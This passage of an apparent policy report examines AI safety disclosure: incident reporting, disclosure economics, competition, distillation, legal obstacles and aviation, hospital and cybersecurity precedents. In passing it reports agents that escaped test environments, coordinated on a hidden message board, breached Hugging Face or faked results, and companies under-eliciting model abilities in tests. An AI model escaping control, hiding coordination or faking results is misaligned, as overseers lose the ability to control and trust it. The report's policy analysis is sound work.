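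Another approach is to require companies to report only the gravest incidents. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, one supporter of a federal database said that companies should have to report deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and threats involving weapons of mass destruction, but could report near misses voluntarily. This would limit the number of reports, but it would also exempt the incidents that companies can most easily hide, and the Hugging Face breach might not qualify for compulsory reporting.

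Reporting also raises a security concern, because a report on how an agent broke out may describe a hole that other systems still have. A government office full of such reports would be an attractive target for hackers. Delaying the details would solve part of this problem. Hugging Face described the route of the attack after it had closed the hole, and a law could require a short notice at first and the details once the company had fixed the hole. The office would still need to protect its old reports well.

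Wider duties might also lead companies to keep less candid records. The employees who let the test continue in June presumably acted in good faith. If they had known that a regulator might read their notes, they might have stopped the test or written less down. A lawyer could advise staff to discuss doubts by telephone. Aviation and medicine protect some reports for this reason, and GovAI's proposed safe harbour has a similar aim.

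A company can also avoid reporting incidents by not looking for them. When Anthropic disclosed its own incidents, a critic quoted by CTech said it seemed that "they weren't even looking". Anthropic replied that it had monitoring but had not set it up for that situation because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner. If a law required reporting but not monitoring, a careless developer would have a cleaner record than a careful one. Arnold and Llerena therefore want minimum requirements for the assessments that trigger reports, and OpenAI's request to California includes monitoring.

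The objection about candour seems the hardest to answer, because nobody can count the notes people choose not to write. The objection about volume is mainly a drafting problem. None of these objections is much of an argument against keeping logs, which machines write automatically and the company can keep internal until an investigator asks for them.

Companies could share lessons privately instead. The Frontier Model Forum's member companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have an agreement to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, but the Future of Life Institute found it unclear how they use the agreement in practice. The Forum distinguishes this voluntary exchange from formal reporting to governments in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). Private exchange can spread lessons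 quickly among developers, but it doesn't help outsiders judge how safe those companies are.

### What public databases capture

Anyone can already look up AI incidents in public databases. The AI Incident Database, which Partnership on AI set up, collects reports of harm from AI systems in use. The OECD runs a monitor that finds incidents and hazards in news articles and summarises them with AI.

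These databases are useful for recording harms that happen in public, such as a chatbot giving dangerous advice or a car hitting a pedestrian. They depend on somebody noticing and publishing the event, so they miss most near misses and nearly everything that happens inside AI developers. In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024), Dixon and Frase found that the United States had no coordinated policy for collecting incidents and learning from them.

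Databases that rely on news also include things that are not incidents. One entry in the monitor, OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), is about a company reorganisation, which the monitor classed as relevant because losing a safety team could plausibly lead to harm later. No database that relies on news could have included the message board in May, because no journalist knew about it. A researcher who counted entries to see whether AI was becoming more dangerous would partly be measuring how much journalists write about AI.

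Specialists can build better lists of incidents when companies and testers disclose more. METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants companies to track such cases systematically, and independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones. Its list can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because nobody outside the companies knows how many agent runs went well or how many failures went unreported. A developer with 20 entries may be more careless than one with two, or it may look harder for failures and report them more readily.

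## What disclosure costs a company in competition

Physicists also compete with each other. Feger and colleagues note that the similar goals of ATLAS and CMS make them competitors. Both run detectors at the same collider and look for the same particles, and each would like to find them first. The LHC collaborations mostly work independently so that one can check another's results.

Physicists also compete within a collaboration. A CMS doctoral student said the rule is that "everyone can study everything", but anyone who publishes just before another group finishes the same topic can expect an angry message. She thought people who knew about each other's unfinished work might collaborate instead. A CMS convener said the collaboration was too big for him to know whether somebody was already working on a topic. More openness would help these physicists because two groups would be less likely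 to duplicate work by accident. But if a company reveals an unfinished product, its rivals may use the idea.

Competition discourages sharing less in particle physics than in AI development. Physicists earn credit by publishing, so they gain little by keeping a result secret. A second result is also valuable because it can confirm the first. When ATLAS and CMS announced the Higgs boson on the same day in 2012, each result made the other more believable. Many of the same governments fund both experiments and gain nothing when one beats the other, and neither experiment has customers to lose. Collision data also lose little of their scientific value during CERN's embargo.

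### Why silence should not last

Economic theory suggests that competing companies should reveal almost everything about the quality of their products. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) traces the argument to separate 1981 papers by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom.

Suppose three AI companies, Ash, Birch and Cedar, have safety scores of 90, 60 and 30. Each knows its own score and can prove it for free. Customers know the three scores but not which company has which, and they pay a company whatever they believe its score to be.

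If all three stay silent, customers pay each of them the average:

(90 + 60 + 30) / 3 = 60

Ash can get 90 by publishing its score, so it does. Customers now know that the two silent companies have scores of 60 and 30, and pay each (60 + 30) / 2 = 45. Birch therefore publishes as well and gets 60. Cedar is the only silent company left, so customers know its score is 30 whether or not it publishes.

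Economists call this process unravelling. If it worked perfectly, a law requiring disclosure would be a waste of money.

Now suppose that publishing a score costs 20, because it takes work or gives something away to competitors:

| Company | If it publishes | If it stays silent | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 90 − 20 = 70 | 60 | Publish |
| Birch | 60 − 20 = 40 | 45 | Stay silent |
| Cedar | 30 − 20 = 10 | 45 | Stay silent |

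Ash compares what it would earn by publishing, after the cost, with the average for all three companies. Once Ash has published, Birch and Cedar make the same comparison with the average for the two of them. Cedar gains the most from the cost, because it keeps Birch from publishing and customers therefore pay Cedar 45 instead of 30. If the cost fell below 15, Birch would publish, and customers could then work out Cedar's score. A modest cut in the cost can therefore expose the worst company by leading the middle one to publish.

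This is a simple version of a model that Robert Verrecchia published in 1983. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Richarson, 2001) summarises its main result: a higher fixed cost of disclosure raises the quality a company needs before it discloses. In a later paper, Verrecchia found that more precise information lowers this threshold, because withholding it harms the company more. For AI, this suggests that better safety tests would lead to more disclosure. When a test is unreliable, a good score proves little, and customers have less reason to worry about a missing one.

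The example assumes that publishing costs every company the same, but the most advanced company may have the most to hide. If publishing cost Ash 35, Ash would get only 55, and all three companies could stay silent.

Customers in the example pay 180 in total whether or not Birch and Cedar publish, so forcing the companies to publish would cost 40 and only move money from Cedar to Birch. Dranove and Jin cite a similar result by Boyan Jovanovic, who found that compulsory disclosure is excessive when firms stay silent only because disclosure is costly. That conclusion is less convincing for AI safety, because an unsafe model can harm people who never bought it. Publication might also lead an official to act on Cedar's score of 30.

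### Tests that may not exist

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, set out to explain why managers withhold information even when publishing it would not affect the company's future earnings. One explanation is that outsiders can't tell whether the managers have the information.

Suppose each company has a 50% chance of having run the safety test, and the companies that ran it publish any score except 30. A silent company is then either untested, with an average score of 60, or hiding a 30. The probability of the second is 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6, so customers pay a silent company

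(1/2 × 60 + 1/6 × 30) / (1/2 + 1/6) = 52.5

Cedar gets 52.5 by hiding its result among companies that have none. If 90% of companies ran the test, it would get only 37.5.

AI developers choose their own tests, so a missing result may mean that the company hid it, never ran the test or ran out of time. Even a bare list of the tests a company has run would make a bad result harder to hide, and it would reveal very little to competitors.

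### The incentive not to test

A law could instead require companies to publish every result they have. But *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1985) finds that, paradoxically, "only if disclosure is mandatory will a seller not test and disclose".

Suppose a company doesn't yet know its own score, which is equally likely to be 90, 60 or 30. A test costs 5. Under a perfectly enforced disclosure law, a silent company can't be hiding a score, so customers assume it hasn't tested and pay it 60. The company is better off not testing, because if it tests, it still gets 60 on average but has to pay for the test, leaving it with 55.

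Without the law, a company could test, publish a 90 and hide a 30. If customers still paid 60 for silence, it would get

(90 + 60 + 60) / 3 − 5 = 65

Every company would be tempted to do this, so customers would stop trusting companies that published nothing. Companies would then have to test and publish the results to be believed, and would end up with 55 on average. The law therefore makes companies richer but leaves everyone less well informed.

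The example assumes that testing has no other use, which is false for AI. To build their models, developers need to test what the models can do, and they would rather find a dangerous fault before their customers do. The incentive not to test is probably strongest when a company expects mostly bad results, such as when the question is whether a model could help someone build a weapon. Dranove and Jin give a similar example, in which a drug company limits its studies of side effects because it would have to publish them.

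An AI company can avoid a bad test result by making little effort to bring out the model's full ability during the test. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* accuses OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of underestimating their models' abilities in this way, and of sharing too little for outsiders to tell by how much. Haste or inexperience could explain the weak testing just as well as a wish to avoid publishing the results.

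The obvious remedy is to make testing compulsory too. California's SB 53 does this only in part, because each developer writes its own safety framework and can leave out any test it fears.

### Where the theory fits AI

Dranove and Jin list eight assumptions behind unravelling. None of them holds fully for the safety of AI models:

| Assumption | AI developers |
|---|---|
| Quality has a single, well-defined dimension | A model can resist jailbreaks well and still conceal its mistakes |
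| Sellers know their own quality completely | OpenAI's leaders did not know about the message board its agents were using |
| Disclosure is free | Staff have to check transcripts and remove sensitive details |
| Sellers don't react to one another strategically | A few large developers follow each other's releases closely |
| Customers will pay for any improvement | Some businesses will, but many users probably care more about ability and price |
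| Customers all want the same thing | A bank and a novelist worry about different failures |
| Customers draw the right conclusion from silence | Many people don't notice that a result is missing |
| Everyone knows how much quality varies | Nobody knows the range of safety across companies |

The theory works better for ability, which customers understand and pay for. On many of the topics where companies reveal least, Wan and colleagues do not expect market forces to improve disclosure.

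The assumption about silence has also failed in the laboratory. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment in which a sender knew something and could choose whether to tell a receiver. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback, and senders' expectations about receivers were accurate on average. AI customers get little such feedback because they rarely find out what an unpublished test showed.

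More competition does not necessarily lead to more disclosure. Levin, Peck and Ye (2005), in *Quality Disclosure and Competition*, modelled companies that sell products differing in style and quality and that pay to disclose. In their model, a monopoly discloses more than two competitors do. Dranove and Jin describe a different model, in which two competitors stay silent even though disclosure is free. If customers learned that both products were equally good, they would choose on price, and both companies would earn less.

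Companies across an industry may also prefer not to discuss a risk that all their products share. Cigarette makers were reluctant to discuss long-term harm, even if their own brand was less harmful, because the subject put people off smoking. A developer could hesitate to advertise that its agents escape from test environments half as often as a rival's, because the claim would reassure some customers but tell others for the first time that agents escape.

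### Warnings that speed up rivals

A developer that warns the public about a dangerous ability also reveals that it may have an advanced model. Ding (2026) formally models this problem in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*. In the paper, a laboratory has proof that its AI model is dangerous. If it publishes a warning, defenders can protect themselves, but a rival may speed up its research.

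In Ding's numerical example, 70% of the laboratories with such proof are at an advanced stage. Speeding up lowers the rival's payoff by 6, but raises it by 10 if the laboratory is advanced. The rival therefore has reason to speed up only if at least 60% of the laboratories that publish warnings are advanced.

A warning is worth 4 to the laboratory. If the rival speeds up, an advanced laboratory loses 3 and a less advanced one loses 1. Reporting also has a cost, which varies between 0 and 12. The laboratory publishes if

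reporting cost < 4 − (loss × probability that the rival speeds up)

Advanced laboratories have more to lose by publishing a warning, so only 18% of them publish, compared with 28% of the others. That lowers the advanced share of warnings from 70% to 60%, where the rival gains nothing on average from speeding up. The rival speeds up after about 61% of warnings. If it sped up more often, more advanced laboratories would stay silent and speeding up would no longer be worthwhile. More of them would publish if it sped up less often, and the rival would then want to speed up after every warning.

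Paying laboratories to publish can then make an accident more likely. At a value of 4 per warning, the warnings reduce the probability of an accident by about 0.02 percentage points. If a subsidy raises the value to 7, more laboratories publish, but the rival speeds up every time and the probability rises by about 0.08 points. Ding also adds a confidential channel to the first case, so laboratories can warn defenders without the rival finding out. The rival then speeds up after only 8% of public warnings, and the accident probability falls by more than six times as much.

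Ding chose these numbers to illustrate the model, so they don't measure the real size of the effect. Ding also assumes that the rival can still catch up. If the lead looked too large to close, a warning might discourage the rival instead. Real announcements often describe an AI model's abilities directly, which leaves rivals with less to infer.

One case that prompted the paper was Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that its unreleased Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. Anthropic restricted access to the model and started a programme to help defenders fix their systems. OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing". OpenAI soon expanded its own cybersecurity access programme for trusted users, which had been running since February. Ding accepts that public records can't show whether the announcement changed OpenAI's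 release schedule.

In a clearer example, unrelated to safety, OpenAI reports that it began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. Companies evidently react to news of a rival's progress. But if a rumour is enough to prompt a reaction, withholding a safety warning may not hide a company's progress from rivals for long.

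In Ding's model, voluntary warnings reduce accidents overall when the laboratory's only benefit is a lower risk of an accident that would hurt it too. The marketing complaint matters here because a laboratory that also gains publicity might publish a warning that does more harm than good.

### Distillation and published transcripts

Competitors can also copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means training one model on the output of a stronger one. In testimony to the US Senate in April 2026, Toner (2026) cited three company documents from that year about the practice: a letter from OpenAI to the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, a Google report on threats, and a piece by Anthropic on detecting and preventing "distillation attacks".

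Distillation gives companies a reason to worry about sharing the transcripts in their safety records. Transcripts show step by step how a strong model solves a problem, and a rival could train its own model on them. A rival can't train a useful model on a table of scores or a two-page account of an incident, so distillation is no reason to worry about sharing those.

For a model already on sale, however, published transcripts would save the rival little money. Suppose a developer releases 1,000 of them, each with 115,000 tokens, the average in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. If the model costs $20 per million tokens to use, a rival could buy the same amount of text for

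1,000 × 115,000 × $20 / 1,000,000 = $2,300

The developer can close the account of a customer it catches distilling its model, but it can't take back transcripts it has published. Even so, 1,000 transcripts are unlikely to make much difference to a company that can afford to train a large model.

The worry about distillation is more serious for material that companies don't sell. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model in 2024, it hid the model's full written reasoning from users and gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons. That reasoning is also some of the best safety evidence, as the investigation of the Hugging Face breach showed. Transcripts of unreleased models raise the same conflict between competition and safety. Distillation is therefore a good reason to control who can read full transcripts, but a weak reason to withhold scores, test settings or descriptions of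 incidents.

### Pressure to release

Competition can also keep a company from producing a safety record at all. *Lab Behavior & Industry*, a wiki page on AI companies, quotes a Financial Times report that OpenAI gave testers "just a few days" for evaluations that had previously taken weeks or months. According to the page, the evaluation of GPT-4 in 2023 took more than six months.

Companies can also release a model before its documentation. According to Stanford HAI, Google was significantly late in releasing the model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5. British lawmakers questioned the delay because Google had publicly committed to releasing such documents.

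A rough calculation shows why companies hurry. If a company has revenue of $20 billion a year and a new model would raise it by 5%, each day of delay costs

$20 billion × 0.05 / 365 ≈ $2.7 million

Two more weeks of testing would cost about $38 million in sales. (Lost sales are not the same as lost profit, and some customers would simply buy later.)

Shorter testing is not always worse, because software can run thousands of tests at once, and a few days in 2026 may be enough for work that took weeks in 2023. Short testing periods are a bigger problem when people have to read transcripts, follow up on something odd or repeat a test after finding a fault in it. Confidential reporting doesn't help with this, because tests that nobody had time to run have no results to report.

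### How much secrecy protects

Most safety results are probably not very useful to a competitor. A developer who learns that 3% of jailbreaks succeed against a rival's model doesn't learn how to build that model, or even how to get its own rate down to 3%. OpenAI and Anthropic published tests of each other's models in 2025, which they would have been unlikely to do if such results were valuable secrets.

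Business customers want agents that don't delete their files or make unauthorised payments, so a company that finds a better way to train such agents gains a commercial advantage. Cotra observes that staff read rivals' system cards for practical ideas, which suggests that even the published material has some value. But a company also benefits from sharing a safety idea if it helps prevent an accident at a competitor, because such an accident could bring stricter rules or frighten customers away from AI in general.

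The larger disadvantage of publishing safety results may be the reaction to them. Anthropic's system card for Claude 4 described how the model might contact the authorities if it thought a user was doing something illegal. In the discussion of a LessWrong post, *On closed door safety research*, one commenter was sad to see Anthropic "punished" for being the only organisation to publish such research openly. Another thought the criticism was fair, because Anthropic had seemed to present the behaviour as a desirable feature rather than a common flaw it had failed to fix.

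Whoever was right, Anthropic's problem was that the public had learned about a behaviour in its model and had no comparable result for other companies' models, rather than that a competitor had learned a secret. In the unravelling model, customers hold a company's silence against it, but in this case a company that had never run the test had no result to explain.

If every developer published results from the same test, none would stand out merely for having run it. Companies could agree to do this, as far as antitrust law allows, or a regulator could require it. No company would have to reveal how it trains its models.

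## Legal obstacles to sharing, and laws that have reduced them elsewhere

When an AI company says it is withholding a safety record for legal reasons, the law may forbid it to share the record. More often, its lawyers have advised against taking a risk, and sometimes the law is just an excuse. LHC physicists seldom face legal obstacles to sharing, because collision data contain no personal information and CERN's founding treaty favours publication.

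| Legal obstacle | Records it affects most | What the law forbids |
|---|---|---|
| Antitrust | Unpublished results and near misses that competitors exchange | Agreements that restrain competition |
| Lawsuits over harm | Incident records | Nothing, but a court can order the company to hand records over |
| Privacy | Transcripts of real use | Releasing personal data without a legal basis |
| Copyright | Descriptions of training data | Some copying of protected works, not describing them |
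| Trade secrecy | Transcripts and test settings | Leaks by staff and partners, not publication by the owner |
| Securities law | System cards and incident records | Misleading investors |
| Security controls | Tests involving weapons or hacking | Releasing classified information and some technical data |

### Antitrust

Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. A company that publishes its own system card makes no agreement with a competitor, so antitrust is a weak reason not to publish. It matters more when companies want to exchange unpublished results or agree to hold back their models.

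US courts treat a few kinds of agreement, such as price fixing, as illegal whatever their purpose. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) treats a joint pause in development as a hard case, because a court could see it as an agreement to limit output.

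Meaning to improve safety may not do much to protect competitors under antitrust law. In 1978 the U.S. Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe buildings. One antitrust expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) cites this case as a reason courts arguably can't accept less competition in exchange for more safety. Sharing a better safety test is easier to defend than a joint pause, because it can improve everyone's products without keeping any of them off the market.

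The European Union also bans agreements that restrict competition, including some exchanges of commercially sensitive information, and can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. It exempts agreements that promote technical progress if consumers get a fair share of the benefit and the restrictions go no further than necessary. Companies normally have to judge for themselves whether their agreements qualify.

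*Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026), by the technology think tank ITIF, says that exchanging information is riskier when the information is strategic, is recent, or identifies individual companies. A useful warning about a near miss is usually recent and often identifies the company. ITIF wants the US agencies to bring back a 1996 "safety zone" as a starting point. That rule protected surveys of health care prices and costs if the data were more than three months old. A warning from OpenAI to its competitors that its agents had got onto the internet would have contained no prices or costs, so it probably wouldn't have needed this protection. If OpenAI had waited three months after the agents first got online on 26 May, it would have given the warning on 26 August, more than six weeks after the attack on Hugging Face.

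Fear of antitrust law limits what companies discuss. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, testified that its members had been cautious even about discussing how to detect distillation of their models. They had not discussed how to counter distillation at all, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. In-house lawyers are reluctant to let researchers contact their counterparts at other companies directly, and an official opinion often takes months.

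Companies still cooperate. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect distillation. OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's models in 2025. Felstead suggests they may have tested only released models because they feared regulators, although each company also had commercial reasons not to show a rival its next product. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

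So antitrust law may well forbid a joint pause, while most exchanges of safety results carry a legal risk that lawyers advise against taking. The US agencies added to the uncertainty in December 2024 when they withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors. They began asking for views on a replacement in February 2026.

### Lawsuits over harm

Suppose an AI agent deletes a customer's files, and an internal record shows that engineers had known about the fault for a month. The customer could use the record to argue that the company should have foreseen the damage. No law forbids the company from publishing the record, but a lawyer would almost certainly advise against doing so.

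Keeping the record private gives limited protection, because US courts can order companies to hand over relevant documents. Companies often have lawyers commission an investigation so that they can claim legal privilege for the report, but this doesn't always work. In 2020 a federal court made the bank Capital One hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, even though a law firm had been involved in commissioning it. When the privilege does hold, sharing the report with outsiders can end it, which gives the company a new reason to keep the report secret.

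Lawsuits also discourage preservation. A company must keep relevant records once it expects a lawsuit, but before then it can usually delete them under its normal policy. If a set of logs has a 1% chance of adding $50 million to a future settlement, keeping it has an expected legal cost of

0.01 × $50 million = $500,000

Storing two terabytes costs a tiny fraction of that. The logs might also help the company's defence, but a cautious lawyer may give more weight to the possible loss. This business risk is probably the strongest legal reason for keeping incident records private.

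### Privacy and copyright

Privacy law can stop a company from publishing transcripts of real use. Under the European Union's data protection law, a company needs a legal basis to release personal data, and a transcript with the names deleted still counts as personal data if readers can work out who the user is. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rare illness and a dispute at a small firm may be easy to identify. The law also bars companies from keeping personal data for longer than they need it, which can conflict with keeping logs for later investigations.

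None of this applies to tests with simulated users or to a table of scores, so privacy is not a valid reason for a company to withhold them.

A copyright case has shown that outsiders can get supervised access to private transcripts. *The New York Times* and other publishers are suing OpenAI for training its models on their articles. In May 2025 a judge ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI objected that this harmed its users' privacy. Its duty to keep new conversations ended that September. The court later ordered it to give the publishers 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and a second judge upheld the order in January 2026. The publishers must keep the conversations confidential. Safety researchers could work under similar conditions, but a company that keeps transcripts for them may have to show the same transcripts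 to people who are suing it.

Copyright suits give companies a strong reason to say little about training data. Describing a collection of books is legal, but authors may learn from the description whom to sue. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a suit over pirated books, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books.

This risk barely affects most safety records. A company can report how often jailbreaks succeed, or what share of a test's questions appeared in the training data, without naming any books.

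### Trade secrets, investors and security

A company that owns a trade secret can choose to publish it, but then loses the protection. An employee or outside tester who has signed a confidentiality agreement may be legally barred from disclosing it. US federal law protects people who confidentially reveal a trade secret to officials to report a suspected violation of the law. An engineer who wants to report a near miss may not be protected, because a near miss does not necessarily break any law.

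Companies can also easily apply the term "trade secret" too broadly. A training method can qualify, and so can a detailed prompt that took months to develop. The date of an incident and the share of test attempts that were graded are hard to defend as secrets, but outsiders can't judge whether the material a company has removed qualifies.

Securities law mostly pushes companies towards disclosure. A company listed in the United States must report a serious cyberattack within four business days of deciding that investors would consider it important. But shareholders may sue over statements that turn out to be misleading, for example if a system card calls a model "robust" and its agents then steal customer data. That risk is a reason to word a card carefully and report a test's limits, but it doesn't justify leaving out the result.

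Security controls are strict but affect few records. A test of whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon can't be published if it contains classified facts, but its authors may still be able to publish whether the model passed. In 2026 the US government put export controls on Anthropic's most advanced models for 18 days. The controls restricted access to the models but did not stop the company from reporting on their safety.

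### What aviation protects

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountaintop near Washington, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but nobody had a system for warning pilots at other airlines, as NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts.

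Since 1976, pilots, cabin crew, controllers, mechanics and others have sent NASA confidential reports of mistakes and hazards through the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Analysts remove anything that could identify the person reporting, publish useful cases and send alerts to organisations that can fix the problem. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) pays for the system but asked NASA to run it because, according to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, the FAA recognised that people would not trust a system run by the agency that punishes them.

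The FAA may not use a report to discipline the person who sent it. If it learns of a violation another way, it will normally waive the penalty when the person reported the event within ten days, did not break the rules deliberately and has had no violation in the past five years. The waiver covers only the penalty, and Shackelford's *FAA Updates Aviation Safety Reporting Program* points out that a finding of a violation can still stand. Reports of accidents or crimes are not protected, and NASA forwards them to the authorities with the sender's name attached.

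People trust this arrangement enough to have sent NASA more than 2.3 million reports, and it now usually gets over 10,000 a month. In 2011 the FAA reported no breach of confidentiality in more than 34 years. The reports NASA received contributed to the rule against unnecessary cockpit conversation at critical moments, but NASA accepts that nobody can count the accidents the reports prevented.

NASA's figures also suggest that officials would not be overwhelmed by reports of AI near misses if their government paid for enough expert staff to find the few urgent ones. In February 2026 NASA received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts, or about one for every 246 reports.

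A similar system for AI would have to protect engineers who file reports from dismissal and from claims that they had revealed secrets. Pilots report their own mistakes to avoid a penalty from the FAA, but an AI engineer has no licence to lose and is more likely to worry about her employer.

Another law covers serious accidents, which airlines must report to the National Transportation Safety Board. The Board investigates and publishes its conclusions. Under the U.S. Code, no part of its report may be used as evidence in a lawsuit for damages over the accident. After the 1989 crash at Sioux City, the plaintiffs wanted to use the report, and General Electric and United Airlines asked the court to exclude it. In a more recent helicopter case, a court struck out a report and the parts of an expert's statement that relied on it, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert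 Opinion That Relied On It*.

Victims can still sue and prove the facts in other ways. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), the bar does not cover investigators' factual reports. A lawyer could therefore use the measurements of a broken engine part, but not the Board's opinion on why the aircraft crashed. It is hard to measure how much the bar improves candour, since the Board also has legal powers to get evidence. But it lets the public read a frank explanation of an accident without allowing courts to use that explanation to decide who owes damages.

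### Hospitals

Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, hospitals and doctors can send accounts of errors and near misses to approved patient safety organisations, which analyse them and suggest improvements. Courts generally can't make a hospital hand over this material, and people who reveal it improperly can be fined. The Act also bars hospitals from punishing staff who report in good faith.

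The law does not protect the patient's medical record, so an injured patient can still find out what treatment she received. It also generally does not protect reports that other laws require hospitals to make. In 2017 Florida's Supreme Court held that a hospital could not protect incident reports required by state law by also putting them in its patient safety system.

In 2019 the US health department's inspector general found that more than half of general hospitals worked with a patient safety organisation, and that nearly all of those hospitals considered it valuable. The hospitals' opinions don't prove that patients suffered less harm. National learning was also slow, because the database meant to combine reports from across the country only began publishing data in 2019, 14 years after the law. The public can't see most of the underlying accounts. A similar law for AI might help developers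 learn from their mistakes without helping outsiders judge them.

### Cybersecurity

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is the closest precedent for AI companies. In 2014 the US antitrust agencies found that some companies hesitated to share information about cyberattacks because lawyers had warned them about antitrust law. The agencies announced that such sharing was generally legal, but their announcement did not prevent private plaintiffs from suing. Congress passed the act the following year.

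Companies can now share signs of a cyberattack, such as a malicious website, with one another and with the government. *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that the law protects this sharing from antitrust claims and some other lawsuits, and keeps the information out of public records. Companies must remove personal information first, and recent official reviews found no breach of this rule. The law does not excuse a company for having poor security, and it does not specifically mention AI.

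Legal protection alone did not keep people sharing. Companies had the same protection from 2020 to 2022, but the number of participants in the government's automated sharing system fell from 304 to 135, according to The Record. FedScoop's *CISA's outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says* reports that the number of shared indicators fell by 93% over the same period. The agency running the system partly blamed a federal partner that had stopped contributing, and companies may have been sharing more through other channels.

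The law expired in September 2025. This tested how much its protections matter, because the expiry removed only the protections and did not make sharing illegal. Before the law expired, one lawyer said some clients would "need to cease" sharing with the government, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Vital cyber data-sharing law appears likely to expire amid looming government shutdown* (2025).

Congress has since renewed the law for short periods. A year later, the head of an alliance of companies that share such information said he had not seen "too much change", although the uncertainty had possibly discouraged newcomers. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul was blocking a long renewal because he wanted new limits on the government's contacts with social media companies. The current extension runs until 11 December 2026. DiMolfetta's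 *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026) reports that industry groups want one until 2035.

This suggests that legal protection helps most when companies are deciding whether to start sharing. Once they have working relationships and a use for the information, they may keep sharing with less protection. The evidence is imperfect, though, because companies probably expected Congress to restore the law.

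### Safe harbours for AI

In July 2026 U.S. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks proposed a similar antitrust exemption for AI. Their bill, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), would let companies exchange information about six kinds of serious risk, including theft of a model, help with weapons and loss of human control. Companies could also agree to delay a model if they first told the Justice Department which risk concerned them and what they planned to restrict.

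A company that relied on the exemption would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and only to reduce such a risk. The bill would not allow price fixing or exchanges of cost information. The government could ask a court to stop an agreement that was likely to increase the risks overall, even if the companies meant well.

OpenAI could probably have used this exemption to warn Anthropic about the message board of OpenAI's agents, because the agents were escaping OpenAI's control. But the bill would not protect companies from claims by people a model has injured, and it would keep companies' notices about joint delays out of public records. It would help developers learn from one another but would not give outsiders any new safety records.

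Other proposals are broader. CEI, a free-market think tank, wants an antitrust safe harbour that also covers everyday problems such as hallucinations. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act of 2025 offered developers immunity from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their models, provided the developers published model cards and specifications. GovAI's proposed safe harbours would cover incident reports.

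Critics suspect that companies want antitrust protection for other reasons. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that the head of the Federal Trade Commission doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both regulation and antitrust exemptions. The Trump administration called the companies' request "moat-digging", and *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls it "a ruse". Most of the experts consulted by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce opposed an exemption but thought official guidance could be useful.

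The suspicion has a precedent. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of using a joint research programme on exhaust fumes to delay pollution controls. The carmakers settled without admitting guilt. AI companies could similarly agree not to run an expensive safety test and call this a common standard.

Protection from lawsuits can also protect negligent companies. Suppose a company knows that its agent sometimes deletes customers' files. Fixing the fault would cost $10 million, and the company expects to pay $30 million in damages if it does nothing. If reporting the fault gave it complete immunity, it would save money by reporting it and leaving it in place. If the law kept only the report out of court, customers could still sue using their own evidence and the company's logs, so the company would have good reason to fix the fault.

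The RISE Act's immunity would not have covered reckless or wilful misconduct, but it could have covered ordinary carelessness. That is a lot of protection to give developers in return for publishing a model card, especially as many already publish one without immunity.

### What a law could remove

Antitrust law is the easiest obstacle to remove when developers want to share test methods, results and reports of near misses. US law probably allows most of this sharing already, so a narrow exemption would mainly give lawyers the confidence to approve it. Official guidance would be quicker but would not stop private lawsuits. Exempting agreements between developers to pause work is more dangerous, because customers would gain safety but lose competition. Lawmakers could deal with those agreements separately.

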